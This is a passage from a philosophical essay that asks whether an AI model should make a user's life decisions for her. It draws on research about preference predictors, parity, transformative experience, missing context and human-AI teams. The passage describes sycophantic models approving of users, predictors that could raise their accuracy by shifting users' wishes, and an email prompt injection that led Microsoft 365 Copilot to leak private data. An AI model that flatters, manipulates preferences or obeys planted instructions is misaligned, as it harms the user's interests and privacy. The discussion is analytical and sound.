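Even a correct prediction may fail to respect the patient. Earp and colleagues describe a strong form of this objection, which holds that other people should decide for her using only the reasons, values and evidence that she considered, or would have considered. Marchegiani gives the example of a model that predicts a patient would refuse life support from her habits of ordering Chinese food and watching horror films, which correlate with refusal. The prediction might be right, but those habits would not be her reasons for refusing.

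Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect someone's wishes without understanding them. If a grandfather wouldn't want treatment when he is in a coma and has less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They add that a model can give reasons for its predictions. It might cite an old email in which the patient, saddened that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that.

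Marchegiani argues that if a patient wrote an email relevant to the decision, the family should read it themselves and check when he wrote it and whether he was joking. If no relevant evidence exists, the model will base its answer on what people in general want, while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani therefore proposes a system that searches for the patient's own statements and presents them word for word, with their dates and sources.

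This argument doesn't adequately cover the cases in between. A patient may have left dozens of remarks that each reveal a little about how much she valued her independence, without ever mentioning medical treatment. A model might combine them better than an exhausted relative could. Still, any assistant that claims to know what someone wants should quote its evidence so the reader can judge whether the inference is reasonable.

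Unlike the patients, our user can respond to a prediction about what she values. If the assistant predicts that she would rather stay because of her sister, she can think about that reason and accept or reject it. If she accepts it, the reason is her own, even if the assistant found it through an odd correlation. If she delegates the decision, she may never get to consider the reason.

### Present wishes and informed wishes

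Some families don't think predicting a patient's choice is the right aim. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what she would have chosen. An assistant faces a similar choice, since what its user wants now may differ from what she would want if she knew more.

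In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton offered an account that favours informed wishes. On his account, what is good for our user is what an ideal version of her would want her to want if that version were about to take her place. The ideal version has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

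The adviser has to choose for the actual person, with her limitations. An adviser who knows everything about the new city doesn't need a guidebook, but she would still want the user to read one.

David Sobel (1994) objected that nobody could have all the knowledge that the full-information account of well-being requires, and his objection seems to apply even to an assistant with wide knowledge. Knowing how much a life would be worth to the user might require experiencing it from the inside, and some experiences exclude others. Someone who has been a famous musician can no longer find out what it is like to live contentedly in a village without having known anything else. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but it would eventually have to recall and compare them all, and it's unclear why we should trust its judgement then.

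Connie Rosati (1995) objected that acquiring so much information would change a person's character and concerns. The adviser's wishes might then have no obvious authority over the person she used to be. Learning every depressing fact about her profession might leave our user unable to enjoy any job in it, but that wouldn't show that the job she enjoys now is bad for her.

These objections don't count against modest corrections such as Lonnie's. If our user wants to move because she mistakenly thinks the new office is close to a station, the assistant serves her own values by correcting her. A recommendation based on what she would want if she knew everything would be much harder to justify, since nobody has data about that version of her. The difficulty is greatest for transformative experiences, such as having a child, which may change what she values.

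### An adviser that applies the user's principles

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) suggested an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fits the user's own moral principles. Suppose a user wants to avoid cruelty to animals and keep her carbon emissions low. If she asked where to eat, the system would check restaurants' menus and suppliers and suggest a restaurant that meets both aims.

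Such a system would be as consistent as Dawes's formulas that imitated a particular judge, and it might also show the user where her principles conflict. If the local farm that treats its hens best produces more emissions per egg than the others, the system can't recommend where to buy eggs until she decides how much each principle matters.

People also revise their principles when they see what follows from them. If her rule about emissions implied that our user should never fly to see her sister, she might conclude that the rule was too simple. A system that treated her original statement as final would be consistent but would no longer serve her values. It should therefore offer her a chance to change the principle as well as the plan. (It is a further question whether she should ever defer to an adviser about what is morally right.)

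### Sycophancy

An assistant can also depart from the user's values by telling her what she wants to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful behaviour, and 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average.

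This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the models affirmed the writers of the Reddit posts 51% of the time and the comparable human rate was zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. HealthDay (2026) describes one of these posts, by someone who found no bins in a park and hung bags of rubbish from a tree. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o commended the writer for intending to clean up.

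Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of several conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Afterwards, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

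The researchers had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise. The models in the first part of the study are also no longer the newest. The effect can still be harmful. If our user wants above all to stay close to her sister, and the assistant tells her after a quarrel that she did nothing wrong, this may please her that evening but make her less likely to apologise.

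Users are also unlikely to correct the problem by choosing a less sycophantic assistant. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' approval may therefore make them more sycophantic. Labelling the replies as AI advice made participants trust them less but did not significantly reduce their effect.

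### Predictors that change what people want

Even a system that never flatters its users could change their values. Villiger discusses Nathaniel Sharadin's (2023) argument that a preference predictor can become more accurate either by learning what people want or by changing what they want to match its predictions.

Suppose 60 out of 100 users want to stay in their jobs and 40 want to leave. A system that predicts "stay" for everyone is right 60% of the time. If it learns to recognise 30 of the 40 who want to leave, its accuracy rises to 90%. But it could also reach 90% by persuading those 30 people that they want to stay. If developers measure only accuracy, the two methods look equally good.

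Villiger gives the example of a Netflix viewer who moderately enjoys a recommended film. The service could then suggest a different kind of film, or keep recommending the same kind until she comes to like it. Psychologists have found that people often come to prefer things simply because they encounter them repeatedly (the mere exposure effect). The viewer has a sensible reason to accept the recommendations, because searching thousands of films for a better one would take more time than it is worth.

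This makes the argument plausible for recommendation systems, but it doesn't establish that assistants change their users' major life goals in the same way. The medical studies didn't test this, because they only compared predictions with people's answers, and the predictors couldn't influence anyone. An assistant that discusses the same job offer with our user for three months could influence her. If it expects her to accept and keeps mentioning the new city's attractions, her acceptance may confirm a prediction that was wrong when the assistant made it.

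She might come to prefer the new city because the assistant told her something true and important about it, which wouldn't be a distortion. To separate learning from influence, developers could compare predictions with wishes users recorded before seeing any recommendation. Our user could do something similar by writing down how much pay she would give up to stay near her sister before she mentions the offer to the assistant. If the amount has changed by the time she decides, she can look through their conversations for the reason.

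## Choices that a person's existing values do not settle

Writing down how much pay she would give up to stay near her sister will help our user only if she has an answer. The earlier calculation assumed that a good outcome in the new city is worth a definite number of points to her, perhaps 65 or 80, even if nobody knows the number. But for some choices there may be no such number. If nothing in her values makes one option better than the other, no decider can find the better option, however much it knows about her, and C1 is false for those choices.

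### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that such choices exist goes back to Ronald de Sousa, the philosopher of emotion, who introduced it in 1974. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies it to two careers:

1. Someone compares a particular career as a corporate lawyer with a particular career as a philosopher, and judges that neither is better.
2. The same legal career with another $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
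3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original careers were not equally good. If they had been, the extra $1,000 would have put the legal career ahead.
5. So the original legal career is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the philosophical one.

Someone who is torn between law and philosophy usually stays torn after hearing that one of them comes with an extra $1,000. If the two options were exactly equal in value, the money would make that one better, just as adding a sock to one of two equally heavy suitcases makes it the heavier one.

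Many philosophers conclude from step 5 that the careers can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. We could get from Talentlessi to Michelangelo through a long series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect. It is hard to believe that one of these small steps makes comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

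Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) calls two options "on a par" if they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Parity is a problem for an assistant that compares options by expected value, because giving each option a number always produces a winner or an exact tie. If moving and staying are on a par, scores of 56 and 50 would wrongly imply that moving is better, and scores of 50 and 50 would wrongly imply that the two are equally good.

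### Ignorance and vagueness as rival explanations

A simpler explanation is that the person doesn't know which option is better. If our user's value for the good outcome could be anything from 65 to 80, moving is worth between 47 and 56 points, and staying is worth 50. If moving came with a pay rise worth one point, it would be worth between 48 and 57. She still couldn't tell whether moving was better, although this explanation assumes there is a right answer. An assistant that helped her narrow the range might find it.

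Chang replies that we sometimes know everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be strange to tell her that one of them does taste better to her and she hasn't noticed. But our user hasn't yet experienced the next five years in either job. *Hard Choices* adds that we need only practical certainty, the kind that lets someone carry on to work when she is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights. Chang accepts that this certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so the reply is weakest for the decisions people most want help with.

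The other rival explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Better career" may be vague in the same way. Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and argues against vagueness separately. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument about Mozart relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as a bad argument can rely on the vagueness of "bald" by removing hairs one at a time from a full head.

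If vagueness is the explanation, there is no hidden answer for a better-informed assistant to find, but it can still help. It could ask our user whether by a better life she means the next three years or the next thirty, and her answer might settle the choice. She could also let the assistant pick. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that a person may settle a vague case arbitrarily, but that flipping a coin is never a fitting way to choose between options on a par, because they differ in ways that matter.

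This makes C1 doubtful when someone has gathered the facts, thought for weeks and still finds that $1,000 makes no difference, though it does not prove that large decisions involve parity.

### Choosing by commitment

Chang proposes that a person can make one of two options on a par the right one for her. *Hard Choices* distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the will, such as a career's salary, from will-based reasons, which come from committing to something. Chang describes committing as putting yourself behind one feature of an option. When someone's given reasons for law and philosophy are on a par, she can commit to the financial security of law and so create a reason that makes law the better choice for her. Another person with the same given reasons might commit to the excitement of philosophy. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives and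 people making these choices to authors.

Chang faced this choice herself, between law and philosophy. In the interview *how to think rationally*, she describes law as secure and favoured by her family but boring, and philosophy as difficult and unwelcoming to women, with a risk of homelessness. She loved philosophy and found that she could commit to it.

On this account nobody else can commit for her. *Hard Choices* describes commitments as solo activities of the will, unlike promises, which need someone to receive them. In an interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares an AI that decides for us with well-meaning parents who choose their child's profession, spouse and city. The choices may not be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. People do sometimes have to commit when another person's life is at stake. An article from the University of Oxford applies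 Chang's view to medical decisions in which the values include relieving suffering, supporting life and respecting parents' rights over their children's treatment. Parents decide for a baby because the baby can't, and in doing so they take a stand on what *they* will care about most.

An assistant can still help with such a choice. Villiger argues that a person can find a reason in an AI system's text and make it her own by endorsing it. For example, if the assistant mentions that the new post involves training apprentices, our user may realise that she wants to be someone who teaches. But if it only tells her that moving is better for her, and she commits to whatever it says, she has no reason of her own for moving.

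Using parity against C2 is difficult because Chang allows that a person may drift, meaning that she takes an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is the easiest. Drifting is rational, because neither option is worse. A user who drifts could let the assistant choose, and Villiger says that it would then serve as a coin toss. She could even commit to the option afterwards, as people do with a partner who began as a casual fling. So parity defeats the claim that the assistant chooses *better*, but it doesn't show that she would be worse off if it chose. She may, however, lose the authorship of her life, which matters more when she is choosing a career than when she is choosing a toaster.

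It is also unclear how strong a reason a person can create by an act of will. Chang says that a person can withdraw a commitment a moment after making it, and a reason that is so easy to cancel seems too weak to decide a career. A less mysterious explanation is that someone who moves to a new city for work will make friends and become good at the job, which will give her ordinary reasons to stay. But she would have to make the friends and learn the job herself, no matter who picked the city.

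Assistants may not notice parity. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par, but who commits to tennis. She will choose tennis every week, as if she had always preferred it, so a system that learns from behaviour will mistake a hard choice for an easy one. Villiger suggests programming AI to look for signs of parity, such as values that differ in kind when neither dominates the other. Chang wants systems to return these choices to people. In the same interview as her career story, she imagines a hiring system comparing Adam, a slow worker whom everyone likes, with Biff, who is productive and unpleasant. Instead of ranking them, the system would report that they are on a par, and the firm would have to decide what it stands for.

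### Experiences that nobody can preview

In parity, a person may know all she needs to know about both options. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes choices in which she can't know what one option would be worth to her. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

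1. To choose rationally, a person estimates the value of each option's outcomes.
2. Part of the value of having a child is what living as a parent is like for her, which Paul calls its subjective value.
3. She can estimate this only by imagining it, and she can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had.
4. The subjective value could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything she does know.
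5. So she can't know whether having a child has the higher expected value, and she can rationally neither choose it nor decline it on that basis.

Parenthood may also change what a person values. A woman who loves going out may come to prefer evenings at home with her family, so when she considers having a child, she has to decide whether her present or future preferences should count.

Paul's solution is for the person deciding to ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like. This has persuaded few people. If unknown subjective value can outweigh everything else, it can presumably outweigh the value of the discovery too. The question also doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options.

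### Replies to Paul

Several philosophers reject step 3. Perhaps nobody can imagine becoming a vampire, but a childless person may have looked after a nephew, loved someone helpless and gone a month without proper sleep. Villiger's overview also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. (This is less reassuring if they predict both badly.)

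Others recommend asking people who have had the experience. *Rational transformative decision-making* (Villiger, 2023) combines their testimony with a person's own history. A woman who wants a child, for example, can infer that having one will probably feel good on the whole if the transformative experiences she wanted in the past turned out well and parents who wanted children report the same. She may then choose to have a child if the known value of doing so, apart from how it feels, is at least as high as the total value of any alternative.

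Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, relies on higher-order facts, which are true of experiences of any kind. From these facts, a person can learn the general shape of the range of possible values, but not where in that range a new experience will fall. Comparing the range with a life she already knows can be enough for a rational choice. For instance, if there is a limit to how good experiences can be and she is already extremely happy without children, she has little to gain and a lot to lose by having them. Villiger argues along these lines that both staying childfree and gender transition can be rational.

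In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes handling changes in values by treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and taking a weighted average of their values. Suppose all of a woman's selves would give a childless life a value of 60. Her past self gives parenthood a value of 30, her present self gives it 40, and her future self would give it 80 if she became a parent. With equal weights, parenthood averages 50 and she should remain childless, but a large enough weight on her future self would reverse that result.

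Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4: 3 + 20 + 32 = **55**, so she should stay childless

Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6: 3 + 12 + 48 = **63**, so she should have a child

Even if an assistant forecast the 80 perfectly, that forecast would not settle which weights to use, because how much she owes to the person she will become is a question about values. Villiger's 2026 paper makes the same point about AI.

### Whether millions of reports would help

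If testimony works, an assistant seems to have a large advantage, because it has learned from more parents' accounts than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Villiger (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it does. People don't rate experiences on a shared scale. If one parent gives parenthood 80 points, our user can't interpret that number, just as she couldn't interpret a reading of 30 degrees without knowing whether the thermometer uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. To convert it to her own scale, she would need two experiences that she knew had the same value for her as for the parent, and nobody seems to have these. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and an experience's value doesn't depend only on how much someone likes it.

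Personal data doesn't remove the problem. An assistant might know how often a woman watches videos of babies, but it can use this only by relying on a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. Villiger concludes that its prediction will reflect either other people's values about parenthood or her own values about something else. Villiger also doubts the value of a "digital twin" that simulates her life as a parent, because a conversation with a real parent who used to be like her should help at least as much, and because how parenthood changes her will depend on the particular child.

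These objections would also count against asking three friends with children, which most of us consider sensible. An assistant could at least offer many more reports, from people more like her. More reports would reduce random error but not bias, since parents who regret having children may not say so in public, and all parents judge parenthood with values that it has already changed. The assistant's advantage is clearest on questions that don't depend on a shared scale, such as how many new parents sleep less than six hours or cut their working hours.

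### Villiger's three classes of choice

Villiger's paper brings parity and transformative experience together in one classification:

| Class | What defines it | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The person could in principle rank the options | Make the choice faster and more accurate |
| Hard | The best options are on a par | Prompt or supply reasons that she may adopt when she commits |
| Transformative | She can't know the value of at least one option | Not make a rational choice possible |

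"Easy" choices in this sense can still take weeks to make. The paper concludes that if a person's values don't already determine the rational choice, an AI's help won't change that.

The classification assumes the ideal AI described earlier and a rational user who can roughly judge how accurate the AI is. With a real AI, the verdict on easy choices is weaker, because the advice may be noisy or sycophantic. A real AI does no better on the other choices, since a flawed system can't find a ranking that an ideal one couldn't. Hard choices also become riskier, because a sycophantic assistant may praise whichever reason the user mentions first, and she may mistake its enthusiasm for her own commitment.

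An assistant is more useful if we don't assume that its user is rational. People agonise over choices that are easy in Villiger's sense, sometimes because they have already spent money they can't get back, and the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment suggests that an assistant can reduce that error. People also decide whether to have children without asking many parents. If Villiger's 2023 argument is right, testimony can make some of these choices rational, and an assistant may supply testimony that the user would never have collected. This doesn't contradict the 2026 conclusion, because the user could have collected that testimony without AI, though it makes the conclusion less important in practice. But a user who can't judge the assistant's accuracy won't know how far to rely on what it collects.

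### Sorting the job offer

Much of our user's decision is easy in Villiger's sense. The easy parts include what she would have left each month after rent and tax, how long the journey to her sister takes, and which of two similar flats to rent. These answers may settle the whole decision. For example, if higher rent would use up the extra salary, and the pay was her only reason for going, she should stay.

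Suppose a woman can afford to take a new job and would find the work much more interesting, but she would see her sister once a month instead of every Sunday. If she has thought carefully about both lives and an extra $1,000 wouldn't settle the choice, the options may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Her answer about the $1,000 doesn't prove this, because she would give the same answer if she were unsure which was better. The assistant can ask whether learning any missing fact would change her mind. If she can think of none, it should tell her that the evidence doesn't favour either option.

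Whether the move is transformative depends on her past. If she has lived in three cities, a fourth is unlikely to be a new kind of experience. If she has never lived more than ten minutes from her family, the move might be a new kind of experience, and she might also come to mind the distance less. Unlike parenthood, a move can be partly tried first. She could ask to work from the new office for a month before accepting, which would tell her more about living there than other people's reports could.

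## Facts about the situation that only the user has

After a month in the new office, our user would know a good deal about the job, but the assistant would know only what she had told it. It bases its decisions on her description, which may leave out the fact that matters most. This objection from context applies even to an assistant that reasons perfectly and knows exactly what she values.

In the first calculation, moving was worth 56 and staying 50, assuming the move had a 0.6 chance of going well. Suppose a friend at the firm has told her that the team she would join may lose its funding, which lowers that chance to 0.4.

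Moving: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 + 12 = **44**

Staying: **50**

Now she should stay. If she forgets to mention the lunch, the assistant will still recommend moving, and she won't find the error by checking its reasoning, because the reasoning is fine.

### Why descriptions leave things out

Often a person knows a fact but doesn't realise it is relevant. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that people who ask what is causing their symptoms may not know which details to mention, whereas doctors are trained to draw them out. Our user may think of the offer as a question about her career, and so not mention that her landlord plans to sell her flat.

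She may also know things that she can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Our user might leave her interview convinced that the manager and his deputy can't stand each other, though she couldn't quote a remark that showed it. If she types that the team seemed a bit tense, the assistant doesn't learn most of what she noticed.

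Some of these impressions are knowledge and others are guesses. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only if the situation is regular enough to learn from and the person has had plenty of practice with feedback. Our user has practiced telling when her sister is pretending not to mind something for thirty years, but she has spent only one hour with the new manager, so her impression of the manager is more likely to be a guess.

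Other facts are missing because she has heard only one side. She may tell the assistant that her present manager passed her over for promotion, without knowing that he had no promotion to give. An assistant may be too quick to agree with her account, but even one that never flattered her couldn't supply the manager's side. She doesn't know his side either, so this gap doesn't make her a better judge than the assistant, but she can go and ask him.

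### The broken leg

Meehl, who made the case for formulas over experts, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 0.9 probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would abandon the 0.9 estimate. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in it.

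People see too many exceptions like the broken leg, which weakens the advantage the user seems to have from knowing about the real ones in her own life. In a study by Leli and Filskov (1984), a statistical rule for detecting progressive brain damage from test results was right in 83% of cases, and experienced clinicians were right in 58%. When experienced clinicians also saw the rule's conclusions, they were right in 75% of cases, less often than if they had simply accepted those conclusions.

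Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) found something similar at 15 firms that used a test to recommend job applicants. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail decisions and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

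A user can be right to override a rule in some cases and still get worse results overall by overriding it too often. Suppose a rule answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. In 5 of its 20 mistakes, the user knows a decisive fact that the rule doesn't include. If she overrides the rule only in those cases, 85 answers will be right. But if she also overrides it in 15 other cases that merely feel special, and the rule was right in 12 of them, only 76 answers will be right.

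Correct answers: 80 + 5 + 3 − 12 = **76**

She was right about every broken leg and still made the results worse.

These studies concern judgements about strangers. Our user knows far more about her own life than a manager knows about an applicant, so she probably has more real exceptions to report. She may also be more inclined to think that her case is special. She can check a fact by asking whether it would change her prediction about anyone else in the same position. A threat to the team's funding would change it, unlike a feeling that this job is different.

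### A trial of medical advice for the public

People can leave out decisive facts even when those facts are on the screen. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,298 British adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

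Participants imagined being the patient, decided how to respond and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios, with no person involved.

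| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right response, given the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as they did on the response, and better on the conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. (If a third of the people with a model named one, those odds would put the control group at about 47%.)

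Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in just 7 of those 16 did the participant mention further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that it had started suddenly. That person was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail probably made a difference, but I don't think the omission excuses the model's answer, because the symptoms both people reported were alarming enough to justify a follow-up question.

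Information was also lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Some had narrowed the conversation themselves by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. One explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

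Nobody in this trial was ill, and a person in real pain might try harder to explain it. But a real patient has to notice her symptoms herself, with no written list to copy from.

### Newer models and better questions

The three models are more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would do better with real users. The trial closest to a repeat took place in China from April to July 2025. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, and then revised it using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The entry gives no results.

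The evidence on models from 2026 comes from simulated patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July with four cases that began with vague messages. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning, and reveals only later that he has diabetes and skipped his insulin, which can be an emergency. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. All the models recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the insulin.

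A short instruction to ask questions before advising reduced the count from 9 to 0, but it didn't reliably bring out the decisive fact, the patient's diabetes. When a simulated patient answered only what the model asked, the diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. These samples are tiny, and simulated patients are poor stand-ins for people. In the British trial, models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

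Asking questions has worked better with real patients. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a medical assistant based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, measured against diagnoses that some participants said they had received from a clinician. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions 77.5% of the time when the model followed a doctor's standard questions and 72.1% when it made up its own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

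This is good evidence that an assistant can recover much of what people leave out. But it measures the accuracy of the assistant's list, not what people did after reading it, which is where the second loss occurred in the British trial.

People don't seem to mind the questions. In a blinded comparison by Sayres and colleagues, 130 people discussed their own health concerns with two assistants and rated the one that asked for more context as more helpful and more relevant. OpenAI responded to a critical study of ChatGPT Health by saying that the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not for single answers, according to the health-care newsletter Daily Briefing (2026). Questions are also the remedy according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), but chatbots still have to get much better at asking them.

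### Whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

Combining a user's knowledge of her own case with an assistant's greater general knowledge may not produce better decisions than the better of the two would make alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people alone, by 0.64.

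When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to help. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to hurt. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

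The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's assistants. Later studies have mostly shown larger gains for people, without showing that a person with an assistant does better than the assistant alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked through written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. To know whether the students contributed anything, we would have to compare their results with those of the model alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 by itself did considerably better than both.

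The AI also did better in Breda and colleagues' study, where SymptomAI produced more accurate lists than clinicians who read the same conversations but couldn't ask the patients anything themselves. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a user who second-guesses the assistant will more often make the result worse.

In many of these experiments the person and the AI saw the same information, so the person had no broken leg to report, and the results are weaker support for C2 than they seem. Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on estimating house prices in which the AI had data about each house and some participants could also see a photograph that the AI lacked. Those participants used the photograph to correct the AI's estimates, and the pair did better than either would have done alone. Our user's case is closer to this one. She has a very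 good reason to correct the assistant if it doesn't know about the lunch, though she has little reason to correct its figures on rents.

### Letting the assistant read everything

With her permission, the assistant could read her email, calendar, bank statements and medical records instead of relying on her description. This would fill in many omissions of the first kind. The assistant could find the landlord's letter about selling the flat in her inbox and see from her calendar how often she visits her sister, even if she didn't know that either was relevant. A fuller description also improved the financial advice in the study of simulated lifetimes.

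But the friend's warning over lunch left no record, and neither did the tension between the manager and his deputy. If the assistant read her correspondence with her present manager, it would see his messages as well as hers, which is better than having her account alone, but it wouldn't learn what he says about her to his own boss. The assistant also has to recognise the important item among thousands of others, and stored information has errors of its own.

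Other people lose privacy too. Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. When the sister wrote to our user about her illness, she was confiding in family. She didn't agree to let a technology company process the message so that its product could give career advice, and our user can't really agree on her behalf.

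Letting an assistant read email also creates a security risk, because strangers can send the user messages. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could pass on private data without her clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The general problem remains, because a language model takes in instructions and information as the same kind of text, and giving an assistant access to more data increases how much it could leak.

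She can get much of the benefit with less effort by asking the assistant which facts would change its recommendation. If it replies that the move depends on whether the post is secure, she will probably remember the lunch. A wrong recommendation can also remind her, because people often notice what they forgot to say when they hear an answer that ignores it. If the assistant only advises her, she can read that she should move, remember the funding and correct her description. She would learn of the mistake too late if the assistant had already accepted the offer on her behalf.

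## Consent to handing over a decision

Suppose the user has told the assistant everything relevant, including what her friend said over lunch, and the assistant would make this decision better than she would. According to P5, the assistant should then decide. P5 doesn't require her consent, so as it stands it would support overriding her as well as deciding at her request.

### Mill's two arguments

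The classic case against overriding people is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that nobody may interfere with a competent adult merely for her own good. One of Mill's reasons is that people usually know their own interests best. He thinks fitting a man with a life is no easier than fitting him with boots, which have to be made to his measure or chosen from a warehouseful.

C1 undercuts this argument, which Thaddeus Pope calls the best judge argument. Mill worried about the public pushing everyone into the same few ways of living. An assistant that has read years of someone's messages might instead fit its decisions to her. If it knows her interests better than she does, the argument supports letting it decide.

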